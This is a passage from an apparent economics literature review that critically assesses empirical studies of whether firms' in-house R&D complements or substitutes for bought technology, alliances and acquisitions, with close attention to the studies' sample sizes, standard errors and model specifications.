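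The negative effect of scientific papers could also arise because companies with good scientists needed fewer outside projects. Arora and Gambardella note that a company such as Merck, strong in both abilities, might form few alliances because it already had enough drugs in development. Their test counted projects but did not measure whether those chosen by the more scientific companies succeeded more often, so it cannot distinguish selectivity from lack of need. R&D spending is also an imprecise measure of the ability to use outside knowledge. Arora and Gambardella chose it partly because research-intensive companies tend to have good marketing and distribution, so its positive effect may reflect those strengths as much as research. With only 26 companies, it is also hard to separate the effects of three measures of technical strength.

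### Belgian manufacturers

In *Internal Research-and-Development Expenditures and External Technology Sourcing*, Veugelers (1997) examined Belgian companies in Flanders that all did some R&D. Companies that cooperated with others on R&D spent more on their own, as did, to a lesser extent, those that contracted research out, but only if they had a full-time R&D department. Companies that spent more on their own R&D also cooperated more often. The theory of absorptive capacity implies the need for a department with its own staff. However, cooperation takes staff time, so part of the extra spending may be a cost of cooperating rather than a sign that cooperation had made in-house research more productive.

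Veugelers and Cassiman (1999), in *Make and buy in innovation strategies*, used a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturers that included innovating firms with no research of their own. In the working paper, Cassiman and Veugelers (1998), *Complementarity Between Technology Make and Buy in Innovation Strategies*, a firm counted as buying if it took out a licence, contracted out R&D, used consultants, bought another firm or hired skilled staff to acquire technology. Of the 439 innovating firms, 283 did research and bought technology, 75 only did research and 43 only bought. The other 38 did research and cooperated with partners but bought nothing. The working paper reports that 73% of the firms both make and buy, but this includes these 38 firms; without them the share is 64%.

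Even so, doing both was clearly the most common choice. Whether the counts indicate complementarity depends on which firms one includes. Leaving aside the 38, 79% of the innovating firms that did research also bought technology. All of those that did no research bought it, because every innovating firm in the sample did at least one of the two, so the correlation among innovators is negative. If one adds the 295 firms that did not innovate, and assumes that they did neither, the share of firms without research that bought technology falls to 13% and the correlation becomes strongly positive.

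Of the firms that both made and bought technology, 51% contracted out R&D, compared with 16% of those that only bought. Cassiman and Veugelers take this as a sign that in-house development makes outside technology more valuable. The two groups hardly differed in their other purchases: 43% and 41% took out licences, 24% and 23% bought other firms, and 58% and 60% hired skilled staff. If a firm needed its own researchers to absorb any outside technology, the licence figures would probably differ too. The firms that did both also tended to be larger, which may explain some of the difference in contracts.

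Cassiman and Veugelers then estimated how the characteristics of 363 innovating firms affected the choice between doing only in-house research, only buying and doing both. Managers had rated how important information from within the company or its group was for innovation. For an average firm, the estimated probability of doing both was 82%, and it rose by about 2.5 percentage points for each extra tenth of the rating scale. The standard error was half that size, so the effect was only just significant at the 5% level. Nearly all the increase came from firms that would otherwise have done only in-house research. This supports complementarity, because firms that valued in-house knowledge highly should have been more inclined to rely on it alone if it replaced outside knowledge. However, the estimates classified 77% of firms correctly, little better than the 73% from assuming that every firm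 did both.

Another of their estimates separates technology bought through licences, contracts and consultants from technology that comes with the people a firm hires or the companies it acquires. Among firms that bought technology, those with their own R&D were about 21 percentage points more likely to buy only the first kind and about 7 points less likely to buy only the second, although the latter difference was significant only at the 10% level. In-house research may therefore complement contracts and licences but substitute for hiring and acquisitions.

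### Choices that suggest substitution

American electronics firms provide stronger evidence of substitution in acquisitions. Blonigen and Taylor (2000), in *R&D Intensity and Acquisitions in High-Technology Industries*, followed 217 makers of electronic and electrical equipment from 1985 to 1993. They found that firms that spent a larger share of their sales on R&D were substantially less likely to acquire other companies. This was true both across firms and within the same firm over time. The comparison within firms removes any permanent difference between them, such as good management or a preference for research. The result also held in several other statistical models.

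However, many acquisitions have little to do with research. An electronics firm may buy another for its factories or customers. Even when it wants the other firm's technology, the acquisition may compete with research for its budget. That is a form of substitution, but a laboratory may still help the firm judge or use what it acquires.

Gary Pisano's *The R&D Boundaries of the Firm* (1990) found a similar pattern in drug companies' biotechnology projects. As Arora and Gambardella describe it, he looked at about 92 projects of 30 large companies, all at or before the stage of animal tests. A company was more likely to keep a project entirely in-house if few small biotechnology firms worked in the same therapeutic area, as the theory of hold-up implies. It was also more likely to do so if it had done more projects in that area by itself, and possibly if drugs made up more of its sales. The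 last result may reflect appropriability, the extent to which a company can keep the profits from its inventions, since a company that depends mainly on drug sales has more to lose if a partner learns its secrets.

Arora and Gambardella raise two objections to Pisano's analysis. First, where few small firms work in an area, a large company may keep a project in-house because it cannot find a suitable partner, rather than because it fears a partner would exploit it. Second, Pisano assumed that the large company starts a project and then decides who should do the work, but in their view small firms started most projects and then offered some of them to large companies. They add that Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson and Monsanto began their own biotechnology research early and also led in forming alliances.

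None of this accounts for the effect of experience. Cassiman and Veugelers report that Pisano attributed it to companies following old routines out of habit after conditions had changed. A simpler explanation is that some companies have a lasting reason to work alone. They would have done many projects in-house and would choose to do so again, even if the experience itself made no difference. Jungbauer, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *The Organization of Innovation*, suggest such a reason. A new drug may take sales from a company's existing ones, and in their model a company that develops the new drug itself has more control over how closely it competes with them. That control is more valuable when the existing drugs are more profitable.

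### Choices by project and by firm

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Pisano studied individual projects, while Arora and Gambardella and the Belgian studies looked at whole firms. Suppose a firm either researches or buys each project, never both, choosing between them at random with equal odds. A firm with one project can't do both, but a firm with two has a 50% chance of doing both, and a firm with five has a 94% chance. In the Belgian survey, excluding firms that only cooperated, 44% of innovating firms with fewer than 50 employees did both, compared with 89% of those with more than 500. Larger firms' greater number of projects could account for much of that difference without any complementarity.

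Ceccagnoli and colleagues also compared individual drugs, and found that companies with more productive in-house research were less likely to get the technology for a new drug from outside. They state that their study does not address complementarity, because a company can develop one drug from its own research and buy the technology for another. Eli Lilly, for example, led in forming alliances, but by their count only 17% of its 12 new drugs approved between 1989 and 2004 relied on outside technology. Pisano's result and Arora and Gambardella's can therefore both be true of the same company.

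A single project can combine in-house and external R&D. Pisano asked what led companies to do all the research on a project themselves, but the projects used for comparison may include some on which a company and its partner both worked. Cassiman and Veugelers wanted data on which parts of each project a firm developed and which it bought, and were confident that these data would show strong complementarity. Pisano's data do not show whether they were right.

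The studies disagree more over acquisitions. American drug companies that spend a larger share of sales on R&D tend to make more agreements, while American electronics firms that do so tend to make fewer acquisitions. Arora and Gambardella left acquisitions out of their 1994 test, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. An acquisition like Bristol-Myers's would fit Blonigen and Taylor's result. The most natural interpretation is that firms with strong research buy particular pieces of knowledge, while firms with weak research are more inclined to buy whole companies.

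Data on firms' choices can show this kind of pattern but not its cause. If Lilly formed more alliances than its rivals, the reason may be that its laboratories helped it gain more from each one, or simply that it had more money. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on what the deals earned.

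## Survey evidence on innovation results

Few surveys record what a particular licence or research contract earned, but some record new-product sales for firms with different combinations of in-house research and bought technology. The main European one is the Community Innovation Survey, which Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, runs in the member countries. Firms report whether they introduced new or improved products or processes, how they obtained technology, and what share of their sales came from new products. Managers also rate sources of information and obstacles to innovation on five-point scales. Most answers show whether a firm used a source of technology but not how much it spent on it.

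Cassiman and Veugelers (2006), in *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy*, used this survey for the best-known test of how in-house research and bought technology affect performance. The figures below come from the article's November 2003 working paper version. Of the 1,335 Belgian manufacturers in the 1993 sample, 714 returned usable answers. Of these, 445 had been trying to innovate, and 269 of those 445 had answered every question the analysis needed.

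Cassiman and Veugelers counted a firm as doing research if it had its own R&D activities and an R&D budget. Their definition of buying technology included licences, contracts, acquisitions and hiring, as in Veugelers and Cassiman's earlier study of firms' choices, which used the same survey. They left out equipment purchases because many firms reported them and probably not all had bought the equipment to obtain new technology. They measured success by the share of 1992 sales that came from new or substantially improved products introduced since 1990.

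| What the firm did | Firms | Average share of sales from new products | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 178 | 20.5% | 21.0 |
| Research only | 59 | 13.5% | 15.8 |
| Buying only | 16 | 9.7% | 16.6 |
| Neither | 16 | 14.9% | 15.8 |

Among firms that did research, the share was 7.0 points higher for those that also bought technology (20.5% versus 13.5%). Among firms that did no research, the share was 5.2 points lower for those that bought technology (9.7% versus 14.9%). The interaction is the difference between these gaps, 7.0 − (−5.2) = 12.2 points, which is large relative to the average share of 18% across all 269 firms.

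It is also an imprecise one. The standard deviation across all the firms was 19.7 points, so the standard error of the interaction is

19.7 × √(1/178 + 1/59 + 1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 7.6

About 85% of the sampling variance comes from the 32 firms in the two groups of 16, which contribute 0.125 of the 0.148 under the square root in the standard error. If one more firm in the buying-only group had reported a share of 50% instead of zero, the interaction would have been three points smaller. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −3 to 27 points. Cassiman and Veugelers describe the result as significant at the 5% level, but their one-sided *p*-value is 0.052.

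The 7-point gap among firms with research has a standard error of about 3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 5-point gap among firms without research has a standard error of about 7, so the true difference could easily be zero or positive. The 7-point gap alone does not indicate complementarity, because it would also appear if buying added 7 points to the share of every firm, with or without research.

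The 16 firms that neither did research nor bought technology are also an odd benchmark. They are in the sample only because they reported innovating, which most such firms presumably do not. They earned a larger share of their sales from new products than the firms that only bought technology. Ten of them had bought equipment or picked up knowledge informally, and others may have been selling the results of earlier work. A firm that introduces nothing new has a share of zero by definition. If the benchmark were zero instead of 14.9%, the interaction would be 7.0 − 9.7 = −2.7 points, and the two activities would look like weak substitutes. The survey is therefore better evidence on how innovating firms should combine the two activities than on how a firm should start innovating.

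### Adjusting for differences between firms

Cassiman and Veugelers next ran a regression that controlled for industry, size, exports, obstacles to innovation, and innovation spending as a share of sales. A firm that adds licences to its own research usually spends more in total, and would be expected to have more new products for that reason alone. Because the regression controls for spending relative to sales, it estimates the gain from dividing a budget between the two activities rather than from enlarging it.

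They repeated the regression in several ways. One version corrected for the omission of firms that did not innovate. Another used a Tobit model, which allows for the 43 firms that reported no sales of new products. A third added measures of how firms protect their inventions and how far they rely on universities. The last two replaced each firm's actual choice with a prediction of it. The table gives the interaction implied by each set of estimates. Dividing the interaction by the square root of its test statistic gives an approximate standard error.

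| Method | Interaction (points) | Test statistic | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.8 | 4.47 | 6 |
| Corrected for omitted non-innovators | 12.7 | 3.02 | 7 |
| Tobit | 21.8 | 5.70 | 9 |
| Further controls added | 13.9 | 5.18 | 6 |
| Choices predicted by a multinomial logit | 4.2 | 0.03 | 24 |
| Choices predicted by a bivariate probit | −17.8 | 0.09 | 59 |

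The first four versions support complementarity at the 5% level in a one-sided test. In the ordinary regression (*F* = 4.47), the estimate is almost the same as in the simple averages and is significant mainly because its standard error is smaller. Most of that reduction comes from allowing results to vary more in some groups than in others, rather than from the controls. The same allowance in the simple averages lowers the standard error from 7.6 to 6.3. Standard errors of this kind tend to be too small when a few observations have most of the influence on the estimate, as the two groups of 16 do here.

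The Tobit estimate is larger because the model gives buying-only firms a share of sales of −3.7% before adjusting for their other characteristics. An actual share cannot be negative, but the model treats recorded zeros as underlying values that can fall below zero. The figure of 21.8 is therefore not directly comparable with the others.

These four versions do not account for unobserved differences between firms, such as how well they are managed. The last two were meant to do so. Cassiman and Veugelers predicted each firm's choice of activities from recorded characteristics such as its size, its reliance on universities and its ability to keep secrets. They then used the predictions as instruments for the actual choices when estimating the effect on sales of new products. If a well-managed firm did both activities for reasons unrelated to those characteristics, its good results would no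 longer count as evidence for combining them. The method assumes that the characteristics affect sales of new products only through the choice of activities.

With predicted choices, *F* falls to 0.03 in one version and 0.09 in the other, and the support for complementarity disappears. Cassiman and Veugelers attribute this to the poor quality of the predictions. The multinomial logit classified 61% of firms correctly, and the bivariate probit, which models research and buying as two related decisions, classified 56% correctly. Labelling every firm "both" would have been correct for 66%, although the classification rule deliberately favoured the rarer combinations. Of the 31 firms that the logit classified as only buying, seven had only bought and 16 had done both. The average share of new products in this predicted group was 16.9%, compared with 9.7% among the firms that actually only bought,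 which removed most of the contrast that had produced the interaction.

The standard errors support this explanation. At 24 and 59 points, they are too large for either estimate to detect an interaction of 12 points or rule one out. The corrected results are therefore uninformative rather than evidence against complementarity. They also leave the original doubt unresolved, because hidden differences between firms could have produced the significant results. Those differences could also have hidden a larger effect.

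Cassiman and Veugelers also describe how a null result could support their theory. If complementarity exists only in firms with certain characteristics, and firms can choose to acquire these, then controlling for the characteristics should remove the effect of combining in-house R&D with external sourcing. Researchers could then claim to have explained complementarity rather than refuted it. This argument is coherent, but under it either a positive or a null result would support complementarity, so the theory could hardly fail the test. When Cassiman and Veugelers found a null result, they did not rely on this argument, and called for better predictors of firms' choices.

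According to the abstract of the 2006 article *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy*, the results suggest complementarity, to a degree that depends on the firm's strategic environment, and studying this environment improves the performance test. The article's reference list includes two works on models with yes-or-no variables, by Joshua Angrist and G. S. Maddala, that are absent from the 2003 draft, so the two versions may correct for firms' choices differently.

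### Reliance on universities, and secrecy

In the article, Cassiman and Veugelers single out a firm's reliance on basic R&D, measured by how important its managers considered information from universities and research institutes relative to information from suppliers and customers. In the working paper, a 10% increase in this reliance went with a 2.7% increase in the likelihood that a firm both did its own research and bought external knowledge. Reliance on basic R&D also predicted each activity separately. They infer that the ability to do basic research helps a firm exploit the complementarity between the two.

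This agrees with Cohen and Levinthal's expectation that a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is not tailored to its needs. But the measure is indirect, because it records where a firm gets information, not whether its own staff do basic research. A firm in a field close to science may have good reasons to run a laboratory and to commission university research even if neither makes the other more productive. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing the interaction in high-reliance firms with that in low-reliance firms. Splitting the Belgian sample into equal halves would leave about eight firms in each of the two smallest groups.

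Cassiman and Veugelers also used this measure to account for the correlation between the two choices. After they controlled for industry, size and innovation spending, the correlation between research and buying was 0.31. It fell to 0.12 when they added reliance on universities, the means of protecting inventions and several other characteristics, and they report that it disappeared. However, the standard error of the second estimate was 0.16, so the data are still compatible with a correlation of 0.31. If the correlation did disappear, the added characteristics might be a source of complementarity, as Cassiman and Veugelers argue, or firms with these characteristics might favour both activities for separate reasons.

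Cassiman and Veugelers averaged managers' ratings of how well secrecy, technical complexity and lead time (the advantage of reaching the market first) protect the firm's innovations. For the exclusion test, they assumed that this protection directly encourages only in-house research. Protection strongly predicted in-house research, with a coefficient of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.13. Its effect on buying external knowledge had the expected sign but was much weaker, with a coefficient of 0.18 and a standard error of 0.10, and was significant only at the 10% level.

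The comparison behind this result again depends on the firms without research. Three quarters of the 237 firms with research bought technology, compared with half of the 32 firms without it. If better protection leads a firm to start research, the firm moves from the group in which half buy to the group in which three quarters do. The effect could have disappeared if a few of the 32 firms had answered differently. Patents allow a rough check in the opposite direction, from buying to research, because Cassiman and Veugelers expected them to make technology easier to trade. Firms in industries where patents work well bought technology significantly more often. They were also more likely to do research, but this difference was not significant, and patents also give firms a direct reason to do research.

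### Later surveys

Vega-Jurado, Gutiérrez-Gracia and Fernández-de-Lucio (2009) studied a large sample of manufacturers from the 2004 Spanish Survey of Technological Innovation. Firms with in-house R&D made more use of external knowledge, but they found no evidence of a synergy between the two in the development of new products. One would expect this pattern if some firms have more technical problems to solve and so do more of both.

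Claudia Schmiedeberg's 2008 study used the German part of a later Community Innovation Survey and examined contract research and R&D cooperation separately. She found complementarity between in-house research and cooperation, but not between in-house research and contract research. In cooperation, the firm's own staff work alongside the partner's, so they have more opportunity to learn than when a contractor delivers a finished result.

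Arvanitis, Lokshin and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of External Knowledge Acquisition Strategies on Innovation*, tested whether buying knowledge (through research contracts only) and cooperating complement each other. They used three waves of surveys of manufacturing and service firms in the Netherlands and Switzerland. They measured the two strategies first as yes-or-no choices, then by how much a firm spent on outside research and how many partners it had. They used instruments because firms choose their own strategies, and also allowed for lasting differences between firms. Buying and cooperating were each associated with more sales of new products, but there was little statistical evidence of an additional gain from doing both, although the Dutch data gave some indication of one.

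Arvanitis and colleagues included only firms that did research, so this is not a test of in-house research against buying. One of their reasons was that practically no firm without its own research contracted research out or cooperated. Testing how buying alone affects performance requires firms that buy without doing their own research. The Belgian survey had 16 of them, using a much broader definition of buying, while the Dutch and Swiss surveys had hardly any.

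Arvanitis and colleagues also review earlier work that used other measures of success. Beneito (2006) studied Spanish firms over several years, comparing significant innovations, which led to patents, with incremental ones, which led to utility models, a lesser form of protection. In-house research alone could produce both kinds, but contract research produced significant innovations only when the firm combined it with its own research. Adams and Marcu (2004) found that sourcing R&D from outside saved American industrial laboratories money but had no effect on their patents or new products, whereas research joint ventures and in-house research increased innovation.

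### Differences in measures

Studies define buying in different ways, which explains some of the disagreement. The Belgian definition combines four routes. Across the 269 firms, in-house research had a correlation of 0.21 with contracting, 0.09 with licensing, 0.08 with hiring and −0.02 with acquisitions. In a sample of this size, only the correlation with contracting is clearly different from zero. A result for "buying" is therefore an average over routes that may work differently, and it will vary with how common each route is in a given country.

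How a study classifies cooperation can also affect its results. The Belgian study counted firms that did research and cooperated with partners, but bought no external knowledge, as doing research only. If cooperation complements in-house research, as Schmiedeberg found, it would raise that group's results and make buying look less useful by comparison. Grimpe and Hussinger (2013) found that formal and informal technology transfers from universities complement each other in a sample of more than 2,000 German firms. A study that records only formal contracts would therefore attribute some of the benefit of informal contact to those contracts.

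However, definitions do not explain everything. Contracting was the route most closely tied to in-house research in Belgium, but the one for which Schmiedeberg found no complementarity in Germany. This may be partly because the Belgian correlation describes what firms chose, while the German result concerns what they achieved. The 2004 Spanish survey showed the same contrast within a single study.

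The choice of outcome has a clearer effect. A firm that licenses a finished product and sells it has new-product sales but no new patent, so buying technology without doing in-house research will look less productive in a study of patents than in a study of sales. Beneito's results are an example, since contract research alone could produce incremental innovations but not significant ones. Savings such as those Adams and Marcu found appear in neither measure, so an innovation survey would record no benefit from outside work that had left the firm's own scientists more time and money. The outcome is less likely to explain the difference between Belgium and Spain in 2004, because both studies measured new products.

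The scale of measurement does not explain the disagreement either. Arvanitis and colleagues used the logarithm of the share of sales from new products, so they tested for proportional gains, but the Belgian averages show a positive interaction on either scale. Among Belgian firms with in-house R&D, the share was about 50% higher for those that also bought external knowledge, while among firms without in-house R&D it was about a third lower for those that bought.

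Imprecision may account for more of the disagreement than any of these differences. The interval for the simple Belgian averages, from −3 to 27 points, includes both zero and a large effect, so another survey that finds no significant interaction does not contradict it. A survey with the same mix of firms and the same spread of results would need about 800 innovating firms to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 12.2 points in a conventional two-sided test, and about 3,200 to detect one half that size. Some surveys are roughly that large. Vega-Jurado, Gutiérrez-Gracia and Fernández-de-Lucio, in *External knowledge sourcing strategies and in-house R&D activities*, used 2,764 manufacturers from the Spanish survey of 2000, enough to separate buying from cooperating and industrial from scientific partners, though each such division makes the smallest groups smaller.

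A larger sample would help only if it included enough firms that bought technology without doing research. Cassiman and Veugelers observe that complementarity itself makes it rare for firms to do just one of the activities, so stronger complementarity leaves fewer firms with which to measure it. In Belgium, 22% of innovating firms did research without buying technology, while only 6% bought technology without doing research. Complementarity alone cannot explain this imbalance, because it would make either activity by itself less attractive than the combination. The simplest explanation is that research was more worthwhile by itself than buying was. The higher new-product sales of firms that only did research are consistent with this, but a difference of four points between groups of 59 and 16 firms could easily be due to chance.

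## Evidence from firms' research spending over time

Panel data follow the same firms over several years and often record how much each firm spent on R&D, which most innovation surveys do not. The amount matters because a large research budget may help a firm use outside knowledge much more than a small one. A yes-or-no question about R&D puts firms with large and small budgets in the same group.

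Researchers who follow firms over time can also compare each firm with itself, as Blonigen and Taylor did for acquisitions. Economists call a lasting advantage, such as good management, a fixed effect. It raises a firm's results equally every year, so it doesn't affect the changes from one year to the next.

Comparing a firm with its own past does not remove hidden differences that change over time, and firms still choose their spending. A drug company whose chemists have just found a promising class of compounds may hire more chemists, license related compounds and move more drugs into development, all within a year or two. The comparison would then make results of the discovery look like results of combining research with licences. Researchers try to limit the problem by relating results to the previous year's spending, or by using older spending as an instrument for recent changes. The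 instrument works only if older spending has no other connection with current results. Research budgets also tend to change slowly, so a comparison within firms discards most of the variation in the data, and errors in what remains have a larger effect on the estimates.

### How diminishing returns can hide complementarity

Lokshin, Belderbos and Carree (2006), in *Internal and external R&D*, followed 304 innovating Dutch manufacturers from 1996 to 2001. Their measure of buying was narrow: R&D that a firm contracted out. In-house R&D averaged 9% of value added (what remains of a firm's sales after it has paid for materials and services), and contracted R&D averaged 2%. They measured results by value added per employee in the following year. In simplified form, their equation is

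*q* = *η*₁*I* + *η*₂*E* + *η*₃*I*² + *η*₄*E*² + *η*₅*IE* + other factors

where *q* is the logarithm of productivity, *I* and *E* are in-house and contracted R&D as shares of value added, and *η*₅ is the interaction. The other factors include the firm's productivity in the year before.

Lokshin and colleagues estimated the equation by four methods, first without the squared terms and then with them. Two use the generalised method of moments (GMM), with earlier values as instruments. The other two use maximum likelihood, which finds the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. The table gives the interaction coefficient, with its standard error in brackets.

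| Method | Without squared terms | With squared terms |
|---|---|---|
| GMM, changes only | 0.14 (0.25) | 2.00 (1.21) |
| GMM, changes and levels | 0.06 (0.16) | 2.58 (0.80) |
| Maximum likelihood, fixed effects | 0.00 (0.16) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Maximum likelihood, random effects | 0.06 (0.12) | 1.67 (0.63) |

The squared terms make such a difference because both kinds of R&D have diminishing returns, and firms that spend heavily on one often spend heavily on the other. Suppose the payoff from *x* units of in-house research and *y* units of contracted research is

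10*x* + 10*y* − *x*² − *y*² + *xy*

The last term makes in-house and purchased research complements, with an interaction of +1. Suppose every firm buys as much research as it does itself. Firms with one, two and three units of each earn 19, 36 and 51. A researcher who leaves out the squared terms will find that 10*x* + 10*y* − *xy* fits these figures perfectly, and will report an interaction of −1. When *x* equals *y*, the terms *x*², *y*² and *xy* are equal, so the estimated interaction is the sum of their coefficients, −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Real firms do not keep the two in exact proportion, so the distortion is usually smaller, but in the same direction.

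Lokshin and colleagues therefore advise caution about negative interactions estimated in models without squared terms. Their example is a 1996 study by Rakesh Basant and Brian Fikkert, who found that research and bought technology were substitutes for Indian firms.

The Dutch evidence for complementarity is less solid than three significant results out of four suggest. The random-effects method assumes that a firm's lasting advantages are unrelated to its spending, and a statistical test rejected it in favour of fixed effects. Of the two methods that rely only on changes within firms, one produced an interaction significant at the 10% level and the other produced one that was not significant. The largest and most significant interaction comes from the GMM version that also uses differences in level between firms. It is valid only if firms with lasting advantages were not also the ones changing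 their spending fastest.

### How much in-house research is enough

Lokshin and colleagues conclude that contracted R&D raises productivity only if a firm does sufficient research of its own. They do not put a figure on "sufficient", but their preferred GMM estimates imply one. The effect of a little more contracted R&D on productivity is

0.126 − 6.93*E* + 2.58*I*

For a firm that contracts out the average 2% of value added in R&D, contracting out more raises productivity only if in-house R&D exceeds about 0.5% of value added. Contracting out another 1% of value added raises productivity by about 0.2% if in-house R&D is at its average of 9%, and by about 0.5% if it is 20%. The threshold rises to 8.5% for a firm that already contracts out 5% of value added and to 22% for one that contracts out 10%. In-house R&D must be higher still for the productivity gain to cover the cost of the contracts.

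The threshold is very imprecise, however, because the first coefficient, 0.126, has a standard error of 0.615. If the coefficient were zero, the threshold for a firm with average contracts would be 5% instead of 0.5%, and if it were one standard error lower, the threshold would be 24%. The estimates support the idea that in-house research makes contracts more useful, but they provide little information about how much in-house research a firm needs.

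The published version, *The Productivity Effects of Internal and External R&D* (Lokshin, Belderbos and Carree, 2008), allows for both increasing and decreasing returns and reports decreasing returns at high levels of spending. Like the 2006 version, it finds that in-house and external R&D are complements and that external R&D helps only firms with enough in-house R&D. It also reports that firms can raise productivity by spending a larger share of their R&D budget externally. The 2006 coefficients imply the opposite for an average firm, for which an extra euro of in-house R&D raised productivity about twice as much as an extra euro of contracted R&D. Under those coefficients, a firm with average contracted R&D would gain from shifting money to it from in-house R&D only if its in-house R&D exceeded about 18% of value added.

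Drug companies appear to have a different kind of threshold. *Is there complementarity or substitutability between internal and external R&D strategies?* (Hagedoorn and Wang, 2012) covers 83 drug companies founded before the rise of biotechnology, using data from 1986 to 2000. The figures here come from the 2010 working paper. Hagedoorn and Wang counted a company as using external R&D in any year when it formed a research alliance with a new biotechnology firm or bought one for its research. They measured results by the number of biotechnology patents, and let the interaction between internal and external R&D vary with the company's in-house R&D.

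They found that in-house and external R&D were substitutes for companies that spent less than US$886 million a year on their own research, and complements for those that spent between US$1,364 million and US$2,689 million. Between US$886 million and US$1,364 million the interaction was not significant, and their coefficients imply that it changes sign at about US$1,070 million. In their other estimates, some of which treat alliances and acquisitions separately, it changes sign between US$970 million and US$1,370 million. They suggest that companies with little research of their own cannot absorb outside knowledge well enough to combine the two, or rely too heavily on their partners.

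Most of the companies were on the lower side. Hagedoorn and Wang do not report how many, but average spending was US$492 million with a standard deviation of US$557 million, so at most 29% of the yearly observations can lie above US$1,364 million. If spending followed the skewed, log-normal distribution common for firm sizes, about 86% of observations would lie below the lower limit and only about 6%, or about five of the 83 companies at any one time, would lie above the upper one. The finding of complementarity therefore depends on a few of the largest drug companies.

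The result also depends on the shape of the curve they fitted. They modelled the effect of in-house R&D with a squared term, which forces the curve to fall after its peak. For companies without external R&D, the peak is at about US$1,645 million, beyond which the model predicts that further in-house research would reduce patents. Much of the range in which the two activities appear to be complements lies beyond that point. A curve that flattened out instead of falling might give a different threshold, or none.

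According to the coefficients, a company with almost no research of its own had about 29% more biotechnology patents if it used external R&D. A company with average spending had about 9% fewer, and one at the turning point had 22% fewer. Above the turning point, the two activities are complements because the loss shrinks as in-house spending rises, but the association between external R&D and patents becomes positive again only above about US$1,830 million. The companies with the least research therefore gained from outside knowledge even though the two activities were substitutes for them.

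Hagedoorn and Wang describe their method as a fixed-effects model, but it also estimates the effect of a company being American or European. This hardly ever changes, so it would drop out of a strict comparison of each company with itself. The results may therefore still reflect some lasting differences between companies. The spending figures also cover all of a company's research, and more than half of the companies were diversified, many of them into chemicals. A chemical group could pass the threshold with little biotechnology research.

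### Which companies gain from combining the two

Consultants have advised drug companies to stop in-house research altogether. Morgan Stanley recommended "search and development", in which a company licenses all its drug candidates and only develops them. This would make sense if in-house research and licences were substitutes and licences were better value. In *Behind the Scenes*, Ceccagnoli, Higgins and Palermo (2014) examined the relationship between the two in 94 drug companies from 1997 to 2005, using what each had paid for licences. They added up each company's past spending on research and on licences, reducing it by 15% a year because knowledge goes out of date. They measured results by the number of drugs in development or approved, giving more weight to drugs closer to approval.

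They used the translog function, which here includes the logarithm of each kind of spending, the squares of the logarithms and their product. The effect of in-house R&D on the return to licences then has the same sign as

*Z*ᵢ*Z*ₑ + *γ*

where *Z*ᵢ and *Z*ₑ are the percentage increases in the pipeline from 1% more in-house R&D and 1% more licensing, and *γ* is the coefficient on the product of the logarithms. Suppose *Z*ᵢ is 0.3, *Z*ₑ is 0.1 and *γ* is −0.03. The expression is 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.03 = 0, so the two are neither complements nor substitutes.

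In this example, 1% more in-house R&D has two effects on what a company gains from another licence. It enlarges the pipeline by 0.3%, and since licences add a percentage of the pipeline, each adds 0.3% more. But it also lowers *Z*ₑ from 0.1 to 0.0997, so the percentage is 0.3% smaller. The two effects cancel out. A researcher who looked only at *γ* would report substitutes because *γ* is negative, but *γ* measures the interaction in logarithms rather than in numbers of drugs.

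Ceccagnoli and colleagues found that in-house R&D and external knowledge sourcing were, on average, neither complements nor substitutes. The estimated cross-effect was not significantly different from zero in any of six versions, four of which used instruments such as the size of the potential market and the number of competitors. The researchers suggest that the two are complements for some companies and substitutes for others, which is not visible in the average.

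To find out which companies these were, they compared the top and bottom quarters of the sample on three characteristics. The first was absorptive capacity, measured by the number of scientific papers a company had published. The second was scope, the number of therapeutic areas in which a company was developing drugs. A company with broad scope may be able to use one piece of knowledge several times, as with Topamax, an epilepsy drug that doctors later used to treat obesity and pain. The third was experience with licences. A company that has bought many may have learnt how to choose them and how to pass the knowledge to its own scientists.

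All three characteristics moved the relationship towards complementarity in their preferred estimates, which use instruments and fixed effects. Between the bottom and top quarters, the cross-effect rose from 0.0004 to 0.018 for publications, from −0.008 to 0.0005 for scope, and from −0.138 to −0.026 for licensing experience. The cross-effect was clearly positive only for the companies with the most publications. It was still negative for the most experienced buyers of licences, so experience weakened substitution but did not turn it into complementarity.

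The results also vary with the method. Scope had a positive effect in all three methods that Ceccagnoli and colleagues tried, but licensing experience did in only two. Publications had a positive effect in the preferred estimates and a small negative one in the others. Each quarter contained between 19 and 26 companies, which is few for an equation with so many coefficients. Ceccagnoli and colleagues report that measuring absorptive capacity with patents gave the same result as using publications. They also tried accumulated in-house R&D, the measure closest to Hagedoorn and Wang's, but do not claim that it gave the same result.

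Counting drugs may also understate complementarity. As Arora and Gambardella argued, a company with good scientists may buy fewer projects but choose better ones. Ceccagnoli and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses any such gain in value and that their estimates may therefore be too low. Testing whether companies with strong research buy better drugs requires evidence on individual deals.

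### Same stage or different stages

The effect of in-house research may also depend on what the outside knowledge is for. Hess and Rothaermel (2011), in *When Are Assets Complementary?*, proposed that two sources of knowledge are substitutes if they serve the same stage of development, because what they provide largely overlaps. They are complements if they serve different stages, because each supplies something the other lacks. Maintaining two sources for one stage also costs more than it returns, because a company's own scientists and its alliance partners belong to different networks, and earning trust in either takes years. Hess and Rothaermel mention that Merck preferred to explore new fields with its own leading scientists, while Lilly relied more on research alliances.

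Hess and Rothaermel tested this with data on 108 drug companies from 1974 to 2003. They used "star" scientists, who had published more than 28 papers and received at least 861 citations, as their measure of in-house research. Only 0.63% of the scientists qualified, but they accounted for 22% of all citations. Hess and Rothaermel divided alliances into 2,041 early-stage ones, for research, and 1,061 late-stage ones, for development, licensing, manufacturing or supply. They measured results by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and by the number of new drugs entering laboratory and animal tests.

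Star scientists and research alliances were substitutes for both patents and new drugs. Star scientists and late-stage alliances were complements for new drugs but had no significant interaction for patents, which is plausible because late-stage alliances are meant to produce drugs rather than inventions. Both interactions for new drugs are significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, and they come from 56 of the 108 companies. The evidence for substitution in patents is stronger and comes from 86 companies.

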